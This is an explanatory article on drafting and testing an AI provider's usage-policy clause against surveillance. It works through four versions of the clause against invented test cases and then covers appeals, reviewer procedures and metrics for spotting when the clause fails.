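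A filter that looks for exploits would have caught little in these cases, because writing a database query or sorting posts is ordinary office work. The authorities could probably get the phone companies' permission to use their records, so the Malian system would pass a test of owner authorization. It fails the test in Anthropic's surveillance section because the people in the dossiers never consented.

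Two other cases involved tools. Iranian users built a malicious Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks. In June, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was not yet in operation. An export licensing officer would normally see such a product only once it had a foreign buyer.

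All the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its most capable ones, so strict filters on the most capable models would not have stopped them. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic banned every account involved, but Klein said some users had moved to open-source models when its enforcement got in their way. The Malian government ended up running its system locally with other companies' models.

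## Drafting and testing a clause: a worked example

Much of the state spying that Anthropic's investigators described in September 2026 involved ordinary programming and analysis, which a ban on hacking would not have covered. A surveillance clause has to cover such work without stopping security testers and reporters. The sample clause below goes through four versions, each tested on the same twelve cases. The author made up the clause, cases and verdicts as an illustration. No company uses the clause, and reasonable readers could dispute some of the verdicts.

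*Good legislative design*, the New Zealand Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's official guide for lawmakers, treats a clear purpose as fundamental to every later design question. This clause is meant to stop customers from using an AI model to spy on people, or to equip others to spy, without hindering people who test security, expose spying or report on it. The clause covers only surveillance. A separate clause on hacking would still apply, so "allow" in the results means only that the surveillance clause does not prohibit the work.

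### The twelve cases

The Queensland Government's *3.3 Drafting process* asks officials to test each draft law against scenarios to check that it carries out the policy and has no unintended consequences. Choosing the scenarios before writing the clause prevents the drafter from picking examples that suit the wording.

The clause should allow these six:

1. **Exploit proof.** A researcher writes a working exploit for a messaging app, tries it on her own phone and explains it to the app's maker.
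2. **Penetration test.** A bank hires a tester, who writes a program that imitates spyware. It hides from antivirus software on the bank's phones and copies one planted file.
3. **Malware analysis.** An analyst runs a captured spyware implant on a sealed-off computer and sends a sample to a colleague abroad.
4. **Phone forensics.** A journalist asks a laboratory to search her phone for spyware. The analysts run the malicious picture they find on a test phone, and they see messages from her contacts.
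5. **Network defense.** A bank's security team follows an intruder through the bank's network for two days before shutting him out.
6. **Reporting.** A reporter uses company records and flight data to trace a spyware vendor's owners and its sales director's business trips.

It should forbid these six:

7. **Implant for sale.** A company writes a program that breaks into phones and copies messages, for sale to police forces.
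8. **Stalkerware.** A man buys his wife a phone and installs an app he has built. The app has no icon and sends him her messages, using permissions he granted while setting up the phone.
9. **Protest identification.** A police force wants to match street-camera recordings of a demonstration with identity photographs.
10. **Mass interception.** A state-owned phone company wants a system that indexes every subscriber's messages.
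11. **Unmasking.** An official compares years of public posts to find out who runs a dissident's anonymous account.
12. **Added stealth.** A spyware company wants to hide its existing product from a new antivirus program.

The verdicts assume that the AI company knows these facts. If the wording can be read two ways, the verdict is based on the reading that gives the wrong answer, because researchers and spyware vendors will read a vague rule differently.

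### Version 1: technique

> Customers may not use the service to create, change, run or share software that avoids monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that extracts data from the device or runs outside code on it.

This is the 2013 Wassenaar definition, slightly shortened. It wrongly forbids four cases. The exploit and the malicious picture in the forensics case defeat the phone's protections. The tester's program and the captured implant both hide from antivirus software and copy data.

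The Wassenaar members left intrusion software itself off the control list, so a drafter who copies only the definition drops the protection for malware samples. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee advises lawmakers to look at earlier models but not to copy them uncritically.

Version 1 also wrongly allows four cases. The husband's app doesn't defeat any protection, because he granted its permissions himself. The protest, interception and unmasking projects don't access anyone's device.

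### Version 2: the owner's permission

> Customers may not use the service to create, change, run or share such software for use on a device without the device owner's authorization.

The new condition permits all four cases that version 1 wrongly forbade. The researcher and the laboratories run the code on their own equipment, and the bank has authorized its tester. The implant for sale and the added stealth remain forbidden because the phones' owners will not have agreed.

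The condition's position in the clause matters. Suppose version 2 instead exempted work "on systems the customer owns". Spyware engineers write their programs on company computers, so the clause would also allow the implant and the added stealth, and it would miss six abuses instead of four.

Version 2 misses the same four abuses as version 1. Three of them don't involve breaking into a device, and in the fourth, the person spying owns the device.

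### Version 3: covert monitoring without consent

> Customers may not use the service to monitor people covertly without their consent, or to create, improve or share tools designed for doing so.

Version 3 drops the list of techniques, so it no longer covers the exploit proof. It forbids the stalkerware because the wife has not agreed to it, and it forbids the mass interception and the unmasking because the people concerned do not know about them.

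It misses only the protest case. The police could argue that the cameras were in plain view, so nothing about the recording was covert.

But version 3 wrongly forbids five cases, more than any other version. The tester has built a tool for covert monitoring, even if he copies only a planted file. The malware analyst has shared one. The laboratory has read messages from people who never agreed, the bank is following an intruder without his consent, and the reporter is checking the sales director's flights without his knowledge.

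Version 3 therefore makes six errors, against four for version 2, but it is still the better starting point. Revising the list of techniques would never make version 2 cover an unmasking project, whereas the people version 3 wrongly stops belong to a few groups that a drafter can name.

### Version 4: exemptions, a decider and an appeal

> 1. Customers may not use the service to monitor people covertly without their consent, or to create, improve or share a tool designed mainly for such monitoring.
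> 2. Monitoring people means collecting or analyzing data to learn their identity, location, communications, activities or associations. Monitoring is covert if the people monitored do not know that it is happening or what it is for. The owner of a device cannot consent for the person who uses it.
> 3. This clause does not prohibit:
>    - testing a system's security with the written authorization of its owner
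>    - analyzing surveillance tools to detect, explain or remove them, and sharing samples for that purpose
>    - searching a device for signs of surveillance at the request of the person who uses it
>    - following an intruder's activity on a network to protect that network
>    - reporting to the public on the business of a company or public body and the people who run it
> 4. An exemption ends as soon as the customer collects more personal data than the exempt work needs, uses the data for something else, or passes data or a tool to someone who the customer has reason to know will use it for covert monitoring without consent.
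> 5. Before the company suspends an account, a trained reviewer decides whether an exemption applies and gives the customer the reason. The company may suspend an account immediately to prevent serious harm, but a reviewer must then decide within three days.
> 6. The customer may appeal within 30 days and submit new evidence. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision must answer within 14 days.

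The table compares the four versions.

| Case | Right answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit proof | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Penetration test | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow |
| Malware analysis | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow |
| Phone forensics | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow |
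| Network defense | Allow | Allow | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow |
| Reporting | Allow | Allow | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Allow |
| Implant for sale | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Stalkerware | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Forbid | Forbid |
| Protest identification | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Forbid |
| Mass interception | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Forbid | Forbid |
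| Unmasking | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Forbid | Forbid |
| Added stealth | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| **Wrongly forbidden** | | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Wrongly allowed** | | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The word "mainly" in paragraph 1 keeps ordinary databases and network tools out of the clause, even though someone could use them for spying. Paragraph 2 settles the protest case, because people at a demonstration may see the cameras without knowing that the police will use the recordings to identify them. Its last sentence deals with the husband who owns the phone.

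Each exemption in paragraph 3 covers one of the five cases that version 3 wrongly forbade, and each specifies either a purpose or a person who must agree. A general exemption for "security research" would have been shorter, but the spyware company could use it to justify the added stealth.

The lapse rule limits these exemptions. The tester loses his exemption if he reads an employee's private messages, but the work he did before that stays permitted. Anthropic's policy requires that exempt work serve no prohibited purpose. The lapse rule omits this condition, which could cancel the exemptions.

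The rule also depends on what the customer does or has reason to know at the time. *Legislative drafting* (2026), a fictional example from the UK's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, shows why this matters. A department wants businesses with a turnover of £1 million or more to report their sales of fizzy pineapple drinks. The drafter points out that a business can't know at the start of a year whether its turnover that year will reach £1 million, and suggests using an earlier year's turnover.

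Paragraph 5 gives the decision to a person because automatic filters wrongly flag many legitimate users when abuse is rare. It also requires a reason for the decision. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says OpenAI "may" notify users of its reasons when it acts against them.

The clause includes an appeal, which drafters easily overlook. In the pineapple example, the instructions include a penalty but no appeal, and the drafter warns that Parliament will expect one. The deadlines follow the checklist in Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, which covers whether a company discloses how, and how quickly, it reviews appeals.

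New evidence matters because a second reviewer who sees only what the first one saw will often repeat the mistake. *User Appeals*, part of a Trust & Safety Professional Association training course, makes this point but notes that handling additional information takes considerable resources. A reviewer can easily check a bank's authorization letter, but a reporter may have to protect her sources, so the reviewer should accept her published work or a letter from her editor instead.

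Losing an account may be too weak a penalty. The drafter of the pineapple clause wondered whether a large business would pay a £2,000 fine and ignore the duty. A spyware company could likewise accept the loss of its account and open another. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a different account, and the policy containing the sample clause would need a similar rule.

### Testing version 4 on fresh cases

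A perfect score on the twelve cases is weak evidence, because the author wrote the exemptions to fit them. In Queensland another drafter, usually a more senior one, reviews a bill when it is almost finished. A second reviewer of the sample clause should bring cases that the first drafter has not seen. The six new cases below are also the author's own.

| Fresh case | Right answer | Version 4 | Possible repair |
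|---|---|---|---|
| An employer tells each employee in writing that it scans work laptops for malware | Allow | Allow | None needed |
| A domestic-violence adviser searches a client's phone for hidden apps at her request | Allow | Allow | None needed |
| A father turns on location sharing on his six-year-old's phone without telling her | Allow | Forbid (wrong) | Let parents consent for young children |
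| Police put up signs announcing that cameras will identify everyone at a demonstration | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | Count only notice given to each person directly |
| A developer sells an exploit to a company that he knows makes phone spyware | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | Forbid supplying parts to a buyer known to make such tools |
| A state newspaper's reporter compiles a file on an exiled editor who runs a small publishing company | Forbid | Allow (wrong) | None that works on wording alone |

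Version 4 gets four of the six cases wrong. Its real error rate would be lower, because a reviewer picks such cases to find weak points, but the score of twelve out of twelve clearly overstated its accuracy.

Most of the repairs create new problems. If a sign or a published law no longer counts as notice, a government cannot excuse mass interception by announcing it, but a shop that relies on a sign beside its security cameras breaks the rule. A father who secretly reads his sixteen-year-old's messages could claim the exemption for parents, so the drafter has to choose the age at which it ends. The rule on exploits must cover only supplying them to a particular buyer, because a researcher who publishes an exploit knows that spyware companies can read it.

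TSPA's *Policy Development* describes the same problem on social media. A ban on nude female nipples removes photographs of breastfeeding. An exception for breastfeeding then allows fetish images of adults, and limiting the exception to the breastfeeding of children requires a definition of a child. TSPA concludes that an exception, once documented, is "simply an additional rule".

Longer rules are also harder to learn and apply, as Anthropic found with the exceptions it cut from its policing rules in 2025. Many platforms keep the public rule short and put the details in private instructions for reviewers, partly so that abusers can't study them. But a security researcher who can't see the details may drop a legitimate project. A company could publish worked cases like the eighteen here and keep only its detection methods private.

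The second reviewer should also question the policy behind the wording. The *Legislative drafting* example presents this as a bigger part of a drafter's job than finding the right words. Its drafter asks, for instance, why the department wants to exclude alcoholic drinks if the health risk comes from mixing carbonation with pineapple. A reviewer of the sample clause might ask why it protects reporting on companies and public bodies but not on criminal gangs.

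When a reviewer finds a fault, the Queensland Government prefers an example of the problem rather than a rewritten sentence with no explanation. An example shows the drafter what the rule has to achieve and can be used as a test case for the next version. Researchers and reporters should also see the draft, because they know how their own work could fall within it. The objections to the Wassenaar control came mostly from such people, after the members had adopted the text.

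### When the reviewer sees only the request

These verdicts assume that the AI company knows the facts, but usually it has only what the customer typed. The bank's tester, the company with an implant for sale and the company that wants more stealth might all ask how to keep a program hidden from antivirus software. If the reviewer blocks all three, one verdict is wrong, and allowing all three makes two wrong.

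The reporter and the official looking for the dissident both want to link scattered records to a person. Allowing both requests or prohibiting both gets one of them wrong. If version 4 is applied using the requests alone, it will therefore make at least two errors on the original twelve cases instead of none.

TSPA argues that a policy nobody can feasibly apply does not meaningfully exist. Reviewers can apply the exemptions in version 4 only because each one refers to something they can ask for, such as a letter from the bank. They should confirm the letter with the bank, using contact details from another source.

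A professional title is not enough, because users can lie about who they are. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had banned accounts whose users carried out cybercrime while posing as law firms, US officials and a dating agency.

### Signs that the clause is failing

Successful appeals are the easiest sign to count. Anthropic reversed about 1,000 of the 35,000 account bans that users appealed in the first half of 2025 and about 1,700 of 52,000 in the second half, or about 3% in each period. In the first half of 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold to 11.4 million, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 that users appealed, or 11%.

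These figures cover bans for every reason, so we can't use them to judge Anthropic's surveillance rules. The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more carefully. A company that wants to know whether one clause is working has to count appeals for that clause separately.

It also has to record why each appeal succeeded, because the clause's wording is not always the cause. In rvarella's *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation, and a reply acknowledged that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. Rewriting a clause would not fix a software fault, but if reviewers keep reversing suspensions of authorized testers, the exemption for testing is probably unclear.

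A low number of appeals is not reassuring either. Only about 3.5% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026 led to an appeal. Many of the others probably belonged to spammers, but some honest users will have given up without appealing.

A company can measure its mistakes more directly. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that platforms can see all the activity on their services, so they can judge a sample themselves. If reviewers recheck 300 randomly chosen suspensions under the clause and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

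Sampling is a poor way to find abuse that the company missed. If one request in 1,000 is abusive, a random sample of 300 will usually contain none. The company therefore needs outside reports, for example from laboratories that study spyware and find code written by its model in a captured implant.

Researchers who leave are harder to notice than customers who appeal. TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety* describes the usual measures, such as how many users return to a feature and how many accounts close. The company could compare security professionals whose work the clause has blocked with similar professionals whose work it has not. If the first group is much more likely to stop asking for help with malware analysis, the clause is probably driving legitimate work away. Some may have found a cheaper model, so the company should ask them why they stopped.

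The opposite fault is letting abusers pass as testers. Whenever the company confirms a case of spying, it should record which exemption the customer claimed and what evidence the reviewer accepted. If several spies used forged letters from banks, that would show that reviewers are not calling the banks. If the letters were genuine, the exemption itself would be too wide.

Disagreement among reviewers can show up before either kind of harm does. The company can have two reviewers judge the same requests independently and see which exemption they disagree about most. TSPA also lists as warning signs a rise in borderline cases that reviewers pass to their superiors, more complaints that users can't understand the rule, and new features that people use in unexpected ways. Large policy teams increasingly audit their rules once a year, but models can gain new abilities between audits, so the company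 should rerun the test cases with every major release.
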